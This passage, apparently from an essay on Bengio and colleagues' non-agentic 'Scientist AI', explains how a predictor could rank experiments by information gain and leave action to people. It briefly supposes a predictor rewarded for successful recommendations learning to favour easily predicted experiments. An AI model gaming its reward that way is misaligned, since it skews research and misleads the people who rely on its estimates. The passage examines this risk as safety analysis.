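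The calculation uses the same measure of information gain as expected free energy. An active inference agent uses the result to choose its own action, whereas Scientist AI would pass it to a person or the scaffold to decide whether to shut the window. The predictor could rank thousands of possible experiments this way without any tendency to run them.

If a laboratory always ran the top experiment on the list, the predictor would have considerable influence over what happened, but it would not be an agent as long as each number only estimated how informative an experiment would be. If developers rewarded it when its recommended experiments succeeded, however, it might learn to overrate experiments whose results were easy to predict. Bengio and colleagues say that training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions would reintroduce the pressure they want to avoid.

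They allow the wider system to use tools such as databases and simulations to better answer a current question. A learned component may choose the tool, but it should be judged by whether predictions improve, not by its effects on the world. Such a component resembles the ultrasound scanner that chooses its own pulses, which is at most a borderline agent.

This division of labour leaves the Predictor dependent on other people's actions. The argument for its accuracy assumes that a growing dataset reveals more and more about the true causal structure of the world. In the building example, that would require somebody else to shut the window.
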